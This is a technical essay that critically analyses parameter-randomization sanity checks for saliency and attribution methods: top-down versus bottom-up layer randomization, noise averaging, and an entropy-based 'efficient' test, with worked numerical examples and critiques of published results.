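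The main practical drawback is the extra computation. With N = 50, the smoothed test computes 50 maps for each map in the original test, and it does so after every layer. For a method that already averages 20 copies, a single averaged map requires 1,000 gradient computations. Hedström and colleagues also point out that σ and N are additional settings to choose, and that tuning them may not be possible for some kinds of data, such as climate data.

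### How much of the difference is noise?

Averaging reduced the differences between methods only slightly. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods during randomization fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

Hedström and colleagues interpret this as reducing the discrepancy between methods that the 2018 paper reported. But they had already changed the 2018 test's normalization and layer order before they added averaging. The figures therefore measure how much averaging changed their own version of the test, not how much noise contributed to the original results.

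Noise can matter even when the largest gap falls only slightly. That gap depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so the ranking can change a lot while the gap stays nearly the same. In the example of the three invented methods, scores before averaging ranged from 0.12 for the noisy method to 0.55 for the clean one, a gap of 0.43. With 50 copies, they range from 0.20 for the more sensitive method to 0.60 for the clean one, a gap of 0.40. The gap has fallen by only 0.03, although the noisy method has gone from the best score to nearly the worst.

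Noise may therefore have badly distorted the ranking even though the largest gap fell only slightly. But the small fall is evidence that noise alone does not separate the methods. If all of them retained the same amount of signal, removing most of the noise would bring their scores close together, as it does for the first two invented methods, whose gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.04. The real gap stayed far too large for that, assuming averaging removed most of the noise. If σ was too small or the noise was correlated across copies, more of the remaining gap could still be due to noise.

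The comparison between the two networks doesn't settle the matter either. Balduzzi and colleagues found much less gradient shattering in residual networks, so one might expect averaging to affect ResNet-18 less, but the largest gap fell by about 0.04 in both networks. However, their theory concerns networks with random weights, and the largest gap is too coarse to detect a moderate difference in noise. Comparing how far each gradient-based method's curve rises in the two networks would be a more direct check.

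Averaging also doesn't stop a random attribution from scoring well. The average of 50 random maps is another random map, unrelated to the average of 50 new ones, so the expected correlation between them is still zero.

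## Randomizing from the input upward

Averaging over noisy copies doesn't change the order in which the test randomizes the layers. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a faithful map should keep part of its old pattern as long as the lower layers still work as trained, and bottom-up randomization destroys those layers first.

### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

A partly randomized network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, because g receives only φ's output. A faithful method should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. If there are many such pixels, the two maps have the same blank areas.

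How much these areas raise the similarity depends on whether the maps keep the signs of their scores. Suppose φ ignores half the pixels, and the scores of the other half follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. After randomization, the second half gets new, independent scores from the same distribution. The correlation between the signed maps is zero, but the correlation between their absolute values is about 0.47, only because both maps have zeros in one half and positive numbers in the other. Binder and colleagues also warn that the problem is worst with absolute scores.

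They illustrated the argument with a VGG-16 network. They kept everything up to layer 12 as trained, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for three ImageNet photographs. Features such as the outline of a fish, a flagstick and a golf ball still stood out after randomization, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed mostly blank. They also mapped the summed activations at layer 12, which don't depend on the randomized layers. Uniform areas such as the lake and the grass already had low scores in that map.

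The illustration is weaker than the argument because it used a version of LRP in the convolutional layers that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues found that rules favouring positive contributions tend to ignore the later layers, so some of the persistence may come from LRP. The argument applies to any method that gives a score of zero to an input with no effect, including Gradient, but it is exact only for pixels that φ ignores completely. If a pixel has a weak effect on φ, a random g could amplify or reduce that effect.

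*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a similar pattern for its own attribution method, FEI. Under top-down randomization, the object's structure disappeared from the maps before the edges did, because the layers that detect edges stayed intact until late. The paper treats this gradual loss as evidence that FEI depends on learned weights at several depths. That is a reasonable reading, but FEI would rank lower because of the surviving edges if methods were ranked by how fast similarity falls.

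### Skip connections

A block in a ResNet adds its input to the output of a few weighted layers. Randomizing those weights changes only one of the two terms. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network as

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the random weights and B(x) is the part that bypasses them. If an attribution method is linear, the map of a sum is the sum of the maps. The map of B then stays the same whatever happens to θ.

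To test this, they randomized one convolutional layer at a time in a trained ResNet-34, one from each of its four stages, and compared the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated. For the layer in the last stage, they also split the LRP map into a part that passed through the skip connection and a part that passed through the weighted layers. The weighted part changed a great deal, but it was weaker than the skip part, which hardly changed, so the complete map looked almost the same. A similar map is correct in this case because the network's output had not changed much.

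The experiment is most relevant to the one-layer version of the test, because the layers above the randomized one kept their trained weights. A top-down cascade randomizes the final layer first, so the original class scores are lost at the first step. Skip connections still matter in the cascade, because they carry activations from the trained blocks past the random weights above them.

### Strong activations

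Networks without skip connections also preserve some of their old behaviour, because strong activations tend to stay influential when they enter a random layer. Binder and colleagues express this in their second theorem for a single unit that receives non-negative activations from the last trained layer and has new weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.

Let X_L be a group of strong activations and X_S a group of weak ones, with every activation in X_L at least K times as large as any in X_S. Each group contributes the sum of its activations multiplied by their weights. Given that the strong group's sum is positive, the probability that the weak group's sum is at least as large is no more than

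1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, where γ = √(|X_S| / |X_L|)

and |X_S| and |X_L| are the numbers of activations in the two groups. This is the probability that a variable with a Cauchy distribution of scale γ exceeds K.

In the proof, each sum is normally distributed with mean zero and variance proportional to the sum of the squared activations. The two sums are independent, so the ratio of the weak sum to the strong one has a Cauchy distribution, whose scale is the ratio of their standard deviations. This scale is at most γ/K, because there are γ² times as many weak activations as strong ones and each is at most 1/K as large. The weak sum matches the strong one when the ratio reaches 1.

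If the groups are equal in size and strong activations are ten times as large as weak ones, then γ = 1 and K = 10, and the bound is 1/2 − arctan(10)/π, or about 0.03. If there are nine times as many weak activations as strong ones, γ is 3 and the bound rises to about 0.09. The bound grows more slowly than the number of weak activations because random contributions partly cancel, so the sum of nine times as many activations is typically only three times as large.

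The proof in the supplement to Binder and colleagues includes the condition that the strong group's sum is positive. For maps of absolute values, one would compare the sizes of the two sums and ignore their signs, which doubles the bounds to about 0.06 and 0.19. A weak group can therefore occasionally have the larger sum in size, especially if the group has many members, but a given random unit will usually respond most to what was already strong.

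The supplement also estimates the bound for three trained networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), using activations averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. It compares the strongest 5% to 15% of activations in each layer with the weakest 10% to 50%. The probabilities were generally low, and in some ResNet-50 layers they were almost zero because at least half the activations there were close to zero.

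The step from strong activations to high scores in a map further assumes that an input with a larger positive contribution to a unit also gets a larger score. Binder and colleagues prove this for Input × Gradient, for one form of LRP and for Shapley values, a scheme from game theory that divides an output among the inputs. It doesn't hold for Gradient, because the derivative of an active unit with respect to an input is the weight, however large the input is. Gradient's maps may therefore change more than others under top-down randomization for a reason unrelated to noise.

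Zheng and colleagues dispute that strong activations explain why the maps of modified backpropagation methods survive randomization. In a trained VGG-16, they propagated back to the input from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two resulting maps differed when propagation started from low layers, but not when it started from high layers. If the weakest activations produce the same map as the strongest, the dominance of the strongest can't explain why the map survives.

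That result doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the forward pass through one random unit. But it weakens the theorem as an explanation for Guided Backpropagation and LRP, the main examples of methods Binder and colleagues think the top-down test ranks too low. For those methods, the rule used in the backward pass may matter more than the activations.

### The bottom-up procedure

Bottom-up randomization makes the same comparisons as the original test, but starts with the layer nearest the input and works up to the output layer. At every stage before the last, the lower layers are random and the upper ones still have their learned weights. Binder and colleagues suggested this order tentatively, writing that it "could exhibit different (and ecologically valid) properties" because it removes the strongly activated features their theorem starts from. They also suggested measuring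 change only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, or leaving out the part of a map that passes through skip connections. The order can be reversed in any network with layers, but these other corrections would have to fit each architecture, so the test would lose its generality.

The formula for the gradient shows why the lower layers have so much influence. For a network with L layers, the gradient of one class score is

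W₁ᵀM₁ W₂ᵀM₂ … W_{L−1}ᵀM_{L−1} w

Here Wₗ holds the weights of layer l, Mₗ records which of its ReLUs are active, and w holds the last layer's weights for the chosen class. Randomizing the last layer changes only w, whereas randomizing the first layer changes W₁ and can also change every Mₗ, because it changes activations throughout the network.

Bottom-up randomization still can't remove the influence of the input itself. The theorem about strong activations applies to the first layer too, with pixel values in place of activations, so a random first layer tends to respond most to pixels whose values are far from zero.

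### The two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18

Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders on ImageNet with VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They used SSIM with second-moment normalization and did not smooth the maps. In all four combinations of network and order, randomizing a single layer reduced accuracy to about 0.001, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

The saliency maps changed very differently under the two randomization orders, although both left the model's predictions equally useless. With bottom-up randomization, SSIM tended to fall faster, every method scored better overall, and the methods' curves were closer together. LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, now looked sensitive to the weights.

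Accuracy is evidently a poor measure of how much of a network's behaviour survives randomization. With a random last layer, the class scores are new combinations of the old features, so the prediction is wrong even though the same parts of the image may still drive it. With a random first layer, the trained upper layers receive features unlike any they received in training. This fits Binder and colleagues' argument that top-down randomization preserves something a faithful map should reflect.

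The smaller gaps between methods are harder to interpret. The top-down order may have exaggerated the differences. But SSIM has a practical floor near zero, and curves that all drop quickly toward it will lie close together even if the methods differ in important ways.

In their supplement, Hedström and colleagues report that changing the order of randomization affected the rankings of methods only slightly. In the main discussion, they cite the same supplement to say that the order influences how the test ranks methods. The two statements are compatible if "influences" means a small effect. But Hedström and colleagues use this influence to question the 2018 paper's preference for gradient-based methods, and a small effect gives little support for that.

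If top-down randomization were the main reason for Guided Backpropagation's poor rank, reversing the order should have raised it substantially. Hedström and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as SSIM's sensitivity to noise, may have obscured the effect. That is possible, since noisy maps get low SSIM scores in either order. Averaging away the noise and then ranking the methods in both orders would help test this. So far, the comparison shows that the order changes the size of the scores much more than it changes which method ranks first.

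#### Changes inside the network

To find out why the scores fall faster, Hedström and colleagues looked at LRP-epsilon maps for individual layers. Each map explains one layer's output instead of the whole network's. They randomized only the first or only the last layer, sorted the original scores into 100 bins by absolute size, and measured the average change in each bin.

Randomizing the first layer changed the maps for both an intermediate layer and the output layer, while randomizing the last layer changed only the output layer's map, and by less. The paper concludes that bottom-up randomization affects the model's reasoning more.

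Half of this result was certain in advance, because an intermediate layer's output depends only on the layers up to it, so randomizing the last layer can't change the intermediate layer's map. The comparison at the output layer is more informative because either kind of randomization could have changed that map. It supports the paper's conclusion, but only for one attribution method, LRP-epsilon. That method is also closely related to Input × Gradient, and the gradient formula already gives reason to expect that changing the first layer will be more disruptive than changing the last.

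### Methods that ignore the upper layers

Bottom-up randomization may be too easy to pass. Any method whose map depends on the first layer will do well as soon as that layer is random, even if the map doesn't depend on any layer above it. A bottom-up cascade never produces a network with trained lower layers and random upper ones, which would reveal this problem.

The table shows this for invented methods on a four-layer network. Each map loses all resemblance to the original once any layer it depends on is random. The numbers are the maps' similarities to the original after one, two, three and four layers are randomized.

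| The map depends on | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Only the first layer | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Only the last layer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| No layer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Bottom-up randomization can't distinguish a method that depends on every layer from one that depends only on the first, while top-down randomization can't distinguish it from one that depends only on the last. Running both orders separates these cases.

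LRP-z+ comes close to the second row because, as Sixt and colleagues explained, its chain of non-negative matrices evens out what the upper layers contribute. In an invented network with two classes (cat and dog), three layers and two pixels, each unit passes two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. If all the relevance starts at "cat", the split is 67/33 after one layer, 56/44 after two and 52/48 at the pixels. If it starts at "dog", the pixels get 48/52, so the maps for the two classes are almost the same.

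Suppose we now randomize the top layer. The first pixel's final share will be between 44% and 56% however that layer divides the relevance, because the two layers below even out the difference. The map barely changes, so the top-down test detects the problem.

Suppose instead that the top layer keeps its trained weights and the bottom layer is randomized, so that its two units pass 95% and 85% of their relevance to the first pixel. The cat map changes from 52/48 to 91/9, which looks like strong sensitivity to the weights. But the dog map is now 89/11, so the bottom-up test would pass the method even though its maps still barely distinguish the two classes.

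#### Evidence from class scores and random relevance

Sixt and colleagues argue that a saliency method can't faithfully explain a prediction if it ignores the last layer, because that layer determines which class the network predicts. When they randomized VGG-16 from the last layer to the first, one group of methods produced maps that still had an SSIM close to 1 with the originals even after some convolutional layers were random, while the other methods' maps changed.

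They also found the fault without randomizing any weights. On 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the insensitive methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP-z+ maps for the two animals were nearly identical.

A third experiment twice replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers and propagated each version down to the input. If the upper layers matter, the two results should differ. For nearly all the modified backpropagation methods, the cosine similarity between the two results reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. One exception was DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions interact.

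These results leave it unclear why LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation do better under bottom-up randomization. The top-down test may have scored them poorly for correctly reflecting features that survived randomization. Or the bottom-up test may score them well because they depend on the first layer, without detecting that they neglect the upper layers. The SSIM curves that Hedström and colleagues report would look much the same in both cases.

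A bottom-up test could miss a method's insensitivity to the last layers, because it reaches those layers only after randomizing everything below them. In a recent example from *Hidden Monotonicity*, SplitLRP's maps barely changed when the last three layers were random.

*Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of attribution methods for time series, found the opposite. It randomized a network from the bottom, from the top and one layer at a time. On a dataset of handwriting movements, randomizing a single layer made every method's maps unrelated to the originals, which is the desired outcome in this benchmark. Randomizing only the first layer had the same effect. That result would mean little by itself, but the other two versions of the test suggest that the methods did not depend on the first layer alone.

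#### A bug in the 2018 results

Randomizing one layer at a time may not show which layers a method uses. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed whichever layer was randomized. That result would put them in the last row of the table, with methods that use no layer.

Sixt and colleagues got different maps for Guided Backpropagation and confirmed a bug in the 2018 implementation. The bug had kept the maps of both methods identical when early layers were random. Guided Backpropagation still failed for the later layers in their experiments, so the main criticism still holds. However, the method belongs closer to the row for methods that depend on the first layer. The correction also makes its better results under bottom-up randomization less surprising.

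One-layer tests have their own weakness in networks with skip connections, as the ResNet-34 experiment showed. A map may stay the same because the method ignores the randomized layer or because the network's output barely depends on that layer. Checking how much the class scores change would help to distinguish the two. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports that its new method passed both a top-down cascade and a one-layer test.

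#### Replies to the objection

Hedström and colleagues argue that a sound test should fully randomize the model's output, because we should expect a faithful map to change only when that happens, and that bottom-up randomization is more effective at this. Their argument is a good answer to the objection that the reversed order is arbitrary. Because it gives a clearer reason to expect change, a map that stays the same is strong evidence against a method. But it doesn't help identify a method whose maps change for the wrong reason.

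Zheng and colleagues partly defend the modified backpropagation methods. They set most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that removing weights disrupts the process by which these methods recover the input, while randomizing them leaves it intact. The methods therefore respond to some changes in the upper layers, but they may still be insensitive to what those layers learned if replacing the learned values with random ones makes little difference.

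This may not matter for some tasks. Sixt and colleagues give the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features may be enough to explain a diagnosis. It matters much more when a user wants to know why a network chose one class over another.

The best reply is to use a separate test for each purpose. Bottom-up randomization can check whether a map changes when the network's features are gone, and comparing maps for different classes can check whether the upper layers matter. The class comparison uses the trained network throughout, so it avoids the problem of features that survive randomization. It also has limits, since noise lowers SSIM here too and similar maps may be correct for similar classes. But a method that produces identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture is flawed, regardless of the order in which layers are randomized.

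### Using only the end point

Both orders end with a fully random network. The choice of order therefore affects the curve, the area under it and any ranking based on either, but not a comparison between the trained network and the fully random one. Hedström and colleagues suggest that this comparison may be more consistent, and they base their efficient test on it. But it loses information about individual layers. In the four-layer example, a method that depends on every layer, one that depends only on the first and one that depends only on the last all end at zero.

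*Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes a network in a cascade but reports only the similarity at full randomization, averaged over 565 images. It leaves out SSIM on the grounds that activation scales and other structure survive top-down randomization and keep similarity scores high. This criticism comes from Binder and colleagues, concerns partly randomized networks, and applies to other similarity measures too. It doesn't apply to the reported scores, because a fully randomized network has no trained layers left to preserve that structure. Noise would have been a better reason to avoid SSIM, although it also affects the rank correlation that the paper uses instead.

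The same experiment shows that the end point can need special treatment. LIME and KernelSHAP work by hiding regions of the image, but hiding them no longer changed the output of the fully random ResNet-50, so both methods produced constant maps. A constant map is correct for a network that doesn't respond to those regions, but its correlation with any other map is undefined, so the paper set the similarity to zero by convention.

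Hedström and colleagues call for further empirical studies to validate bottom-up randomization. Recent work does not consistently use it. *Hidden Monotonicity* and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* both randomize from the top down, and a catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists full, one-layer, top-down and bottom-up randomization without recommending any.

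Papers don't always make the order clear. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes cascading randomization as running from the top layers to the bottom ones, but describes its own ResNet-18 experiment as running from conv1, the layer nearest the input, to fc, the output layer. If the experiment did run that way, the reported fall in rank correlation shows that the paper's maps depend on the lower layers, but is much weaker evidence that they depend on the upper ones.

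## The efficient test

The efficient test uses only the trained network and the fully random one. Hedström and colleagues measure how disordered the scores are in each network's map and use the relative increase after randomization as the result, rather than comparing the maps pixel by pixel. They expect a random network's map to be more disordered than a trained network's.

### The procedure

The test measures disorder by histogram entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of the map's scores after sorting them into B bins.

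1. Compute the trained network's map for one input and one class.
2. Divide the range from the map's lowest score to its highest into B bins of equal width, and count the pixels in each bin.
3. Divide each count by the number of pixels to get the fractions p₁ to p_B. The entropy is ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and empty bins add nothing to it.
4. Randomize all the weights.
5. Recompute the map for the same input and class, and compute its entropy in the same way.
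6. Divide the change in entropy by the starting entropy.

If e is the trained network's map and ê is the random network's map, the score is

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Entropy is zero when all pixels fall into one bin and reaches its maximum, log B, when all B bins hold the same number of pixels. Suppose a map has 100 pixels and we use four bins. If the bins hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 pixels, the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If they hold 25 each, it is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

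If a map's entropy rises from 2.0 to 3.0 nats, the score is (3.0 − 2.0) / 2.0 = 0.5. An entropy of 2.0 nats corresponds to an even spread over about 7 bins, and 3.0 nats to an even spread over about 20. The unit doesn't affect the score, because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies both entropies by the same factor.

A positive score means the map became more disordered, which is the desired result. Zero means the entropy stayed the same. A negative score means the random network's map was more orderly than the trained network's. Hedström and colleagues set no threshold for a good score.

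A random attribution should score close to zero, because its values come from the same distribution before and after randomization. In the original test, a random attribution gets close to the best possible result.

### The cost

VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so the original test computes 17 maps for each input, one for the trained network and one after each layer is randomized. The smoothed test with N = 50 computes 50 maps at each of these stages, or 850 in total. The efficient test computes two. For 1,000 images, the original test computes 17,000 maps, the smoothed test 850,000 and the efficient test 2,000.

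The efficient test takes less computation because it skips the partly randomized networks, not because it uses entropy. Comparing the trained and fully random networks by SSIM would also take two maps per input, or 100 with the smoothed test's averaging.

Even two maps can be slow to compute, depending on the attribution method. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) applied the efficient test to classifiers of satellite images and reported an average time of 11.1 seconds. Computing an entropy from a finished map took only 0.06 seconds, so nearly all the time went into producing the maps. A single map took 0.12 seconds with GradCAM but 28.6 seconds with LIME, which repeatedly hides regions of the image. Averaged over the paper's five methods and a random baseline, two maps would take about 10.5 seconds, mostly because of LIME.

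### The premise about random networks

A random network usually spreads its predicted probabilities over the classes more evenly than a trained one, so its output has higher entropy. Hedström and colleagues therefore expect a faithful map of a random network to carry less information, which would appear as higher entropy in the map.

Higher output entropy doesn't always mean higher map entropy. For example, a network with ten classes might give one class a score of 10 and the others a score of 0. That class then has a probability close to 1, and the output entropy is 0.004 nats. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 100 changes the scores to 0.1 and 0. The probabilities become nearly equal, and the output entropy rises to 2.302 nats, just below the maximum of ln 10. But the gradient of the class score is also divided by 100, and the bins shrink by the same factor, so every pixel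 stays in its bin and the map's entropy doesn't change.

Drawing new random weights does more than rescale a layer, so it will usually change the map's entropy as well. But the example shows that the two entropies can change independently. Whether a random network produces a higher-entropy map therefore has to be tested, and the answer may depend on the attribution method.

The premise can fail badly for some methods. LIME and KernelSHAP correctly gave constant maps for the fully random network in *Playing the network backward*. A constant map puts every pixel into one bin, so its entropy is zero and the efficient test would give it −1, the lowest possible score.

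Guided Backpropagation may have the opposite problem, because in a wide random network with one hidden layer it returns approximately the input image. A photograph often has a broad spread of pixel values, whereas a map of sharp outlines is close to zero almost everywhere. If Guided Backpropagation also returns the image in deeper random networks, its score could be positive because its map changes from outlines to a copy of the photograph. This might help explain why it ranks above Gradient in the efficient test.

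#### Negative scores in practice

In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) used the efficient test because the original required too much computation for the number of comparisons they wanted. Their method, REPEAT, estimates which pixels matter to a network's internal representation of an image and how certain their importance is. They applied the test to maps of this uncertainty, not to the attribution maps, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two sets of photographs.

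REPEAT scored 0.44 and 0.48 with the ResNet and 0.13 with the transformer. The four other methods, which included Saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, scored between −0.07 and −0.23. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that only REPEAT passes the sanity check.

That conclusion is too strong if the check is meant to test whether a map depends on the weights. A score of −0.2 reflects a change in the map just as a score of 0.2 does. The premise failed for the maps with negative scores, since the random network's uncertainty maps were more orderly than the trained network's. The trained network's maps may still be poor measures of uncertainty, but for a reason other than insensitivity to the weights.

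The way REPEAT builds its maps may also have helped its score. It takes ten estimates of each pixel's importance and sets any estimate below a threshold to zero. If all ten are set to zero, the pixel's uncertainty is exactly zero. If a trained network produces many such pixels, they fall into one bin and keep the starting entropy low, which leaves it more room to rise.

### The entropy curves

Hedström and colleagues tried the test on ten attribution methods and a random attribution, using 100 bins. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on 300 ImageNet images, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. LeNet classified 98% of the digits and 87% of the clothing correctly. The test needs only the end points, but they also measured the entropy after each layer of bottom-up randomization to plot how it develops.

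The curves differed considerably between tasks. Hedström and colleagues attribute some of this variation to architecture, such as the skip connections in ResNet-18, and give it as a reason for scoring only the end points. No method scored highest on every task.

Even after full randomization, no method's maps reached the entropy of the random attribution. Hedström and colleagues treat that entropy as the limit a perfectly faithful method would reach, and conclude that all ten methods perform poorly in absolute terms. They also note that every method's maps changed to some degree, so all ten pass the simple test of whether a map depends on the weights.

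The limit is a questionable standard because it depends on the distribution of the random numbers. Hedström and colleagues drew theirs from a uniform distribution, which fills all 100 bins evenly and gives an entropy of about 4.6 nats. In a map of 224 × 224 pixels, normally distributed noise typically spans about 8.5 standard deviations, so each bin is 0.085 standard deviations wide. Most pixels fall in the middle bins, which lowers the entropy to about 3.9 nats. A method's maps could therefore stop depending on the network entirely and still not reach the limit.

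On MNIST, some methods couldn't have reached that entropy, whatever the model's weights. If black pixels have the value zero, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give them a score of zero. If a black background takes up 80% of the image, at least 80% of the scores then fall in the same bin. Even if the rest were spread evenly over the other 99 bins, the entropy would be only 1.4 nats.

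Hedström and colleagues also plotted the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities as a guide to how the entropy of an ideal map should change. They found that none of the methods followed it closely, which they consider unsurprising because a network has far more parameters than a map has scores.

The network with rescaled weights suggests a simpler reason for the mismatch, that a map's entropy need not follow the output's. The two entropies also have different scales. Output entropy can reach about 10 bits with 1,000 classes but only 3.3 bits with ten, whereas the entropy of a map's 100-bin histogram can reach 6.6 bits in every task. At best, the curves could have similar shapes. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the attribution methods.

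### Consequences of the formula

The points below are analysis. They follow from the definition of the score, and the examples are invented unless a source is named.

#### Maps that move

A histogram counts how many pixels have each score and ignores where they are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged. If a map highlights the cat in a photograph before randomization and an equally large dog afterwards, with the same set of scores, the efficient test gives a result of zero. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), a review of complexity measures, notes more generally that Shannon entropy is insensitive to regularities beyond symbol frequencies.

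Reversing the sign of every score does not change the entropy either, because it only mirrors the histogram. A map in which all the evidence for a class became evidence against it would also score zero.

A score of zero is therefore hard to interpret. An edge detector scores zero because its map never changes, and a random attribution scores zero because its map is always equally disordered. The map that moved from the cat to the dog also scores zero, because the move doesn't change its entropy. The original test would at least separate the edge detector, whose maps have a similarity of 1, from the other two.

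A recent experiment shows that the location of the scores can matter a lot. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully randomized a vision transformer that produces its own explanation maps. The maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that they hardly changed. But the top-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. The paper concludes that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. Entropy could also miss such a change if the top patches moved but the distribution of scores stayed roughly the same.

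*What Pixels Are Enough?* also measures overlap and finds that the selected regions share only 4% of their combined area. Overlap measures take no more computation than entropy, since they use the same two maps. But they don't solve the problem of noise, because two random maps would also overlap only by chance.

#### Maps with few distinct scores

With LIME, for example, the scores can change completely without the change showing in the histogram. LIME divides the image into regions and gives every pixel in a region the same score. Klotz and colleagues used 15 regions, so the entropy could not exceed ln 15, or 2.7 nats.

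If the 15 scores all fall into different bins, the fractions pᵢ are the areas of the regions. LIME draws the regions from the image without using the network, so randomization doesn't change their areas. As long as the new scores also fall into different bins, the entropy stays the same, however much the scores have changed. In practice some regions will share a bin, so the entropy can rise or fall slightly.

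The results of Klotz and colleagues fit this. LIME scored 0.26, 0.23 and 0.16 on their three datasets, no higher than the random baseline's 0.26, 0.36 and 0.17. The formula should give the baseline scores of about zero, so the tables probably show rescaled values. The tables also give the baseline a complexity score near zero, though its raw entropy would be close to the maximum. Rescaling loses the zero point, so a reader can't tell from a score of 0.25 whether the entropy rose or fell.

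#### The ceiling

With 100 bins, the entropy can't exceed ln 100, or 4.61 nats, so the highest possible score is 4.61 divided by the starting entropy, minus 1. The table gives this maximum for several starting entropies, and the score of a map that turns into normally distributed noise with an entropy of 3.89 nats.

| Starting entropy (nats) | Highest possible score | Score if the map becomes normal noise |
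|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.61 | 2.89 |
| 2.0 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 4.0 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

All four maps in the last column end up as the same noise, yet their scores range from 2.89 to slightly below zero. A method whose map starts with low entropy has a large advantage. Noise in the trained network's map tends to raise the starting entropy, so it can lower a method's score here, whereas in the original test it improves the result. This may be a useful correction if noisy maps are less informative, but it also means the score partly measures how orderly the map was before randomization.

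The size of the object in the picture has a similar effect. Suppose a map gives the background a value of zero and spreads the object's pixels evenly over the other 99 bins. The starting entropy is 0.78 nats if the object covers 10% of the image and 2.99 nats if it covers 50%. When both maps turn into normally distributed noise, the small object's map scores 3.95 and the large object's map scores 0.30, although the method and the network are the same.

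Images with small objects can therefore dominate an average. The mean score for these two images is 2.1, but averaging the entropies before computing the score gives 1.06.

Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that object size may influence the results, but Klotz and colleagues write that randomization tests are robust for satellite images because the tests depend very little on the characteristics of the input. The formula supports Hedström and colleagues. In satellite images, a single kind of land cover, such as forest, can fill almost the whole picture, so differences in area could strongly affect the scores.

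#### Extreme pixels

The bins run from the lowest score to the highest, so one extreme pixel can widen all of them. For example, replacing one of the 50,176 scores in a map of normal noise with a value 20 standard deviations above the mean makes the bins almost three times as wide. The other pixels then fall into about a third of the bins, and the entropy falls from 3.89 to 2.84 nats.

The score is −0.27 if the extreme pixel appears after randomization and 0.37 if it is in the trained network's map and disappears, although both maps are otherwise the same kind of noise. This effect is larger in magnitude than any of the negative scores that Wickstrøm and colleagues treated as failures, but their maps may have scored low for other reasons.

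#### The number of bins

Using more bins lowers the score. If the values are spread evenly within each bin, replacing 100 bins with 1,000 adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to both entropies. Their difference stays the same, but the starting entropy in the denominator grows. A rise from 2.0 to 3.0 nats becomes a rise from 4.3 to 5.3, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.23.

The number of bins can change how methods rank. Suppose that, with 100 bins, one method's entropy rises from 1.5 to 2.1 nats and another's from 3.0 to 4.0. Their scores are 0.40 and 0.33. With 1,000 bins, the entropies rise from 3.8 to 4.4 and from 5.3 to 6.3, so the scores become 0.16 and 0.19 and the second method ranks higher.

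Hedström and colleagues chose 100 bins because that number worked robustly across their tasks and methods, but they say it may need adjusting for other data. PnPXAI's *Metrics*, a documentation page for an explanation toolkit, gives ten bins as the default for the toolkit's own histogram entropy, which limits the entropy to 2.3 nats. An efficient test that used this default would not give scores comparable with the published ones.

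They also tried two standard rules for choosing the bins from the data, Scott's and Freedman and Diaconis's, but got inconsistent results. They explain that such rules make assumptions, such as normally distributed data, that don't hold for every attribution method. One advantage of these rules is that an extreme pixel would add more bins but leave their width nearly unchanged. This is because Scott's rule makes the width proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, and Freedman and Diaconis's makes it proportional to the range of the middle half. But the entropy would no longer have a fixed maximum, and Freedman and Diaconis's rule gives a bin width of zero when the middle half of the scores are all zero, as can happen with GradCAM.

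### Why histogram entropy?

Hedström and colleagues chose this measure over the usual entropy of a map because it keeps the signs of the scores, normalizes the map implicitly, and adapts to maps of different sizes and distributions through the number of bins. They consider dividing by the starting entropy even more important, because it makes each result relative to the method's own level of complexity, so scores are easier to compare across methods and networks.

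Binning does normalize the map implicitly, since multiplying the map by a positive number or adding a constant leaves every pixel in the same bin. But the bins depend on the lowest and highest scores, and Binder and colleagues rejected scaling by the maximum because such extremes are unstable. Second-moment normalization doesn't help, because it rescales the extreme pixel along with the rest.

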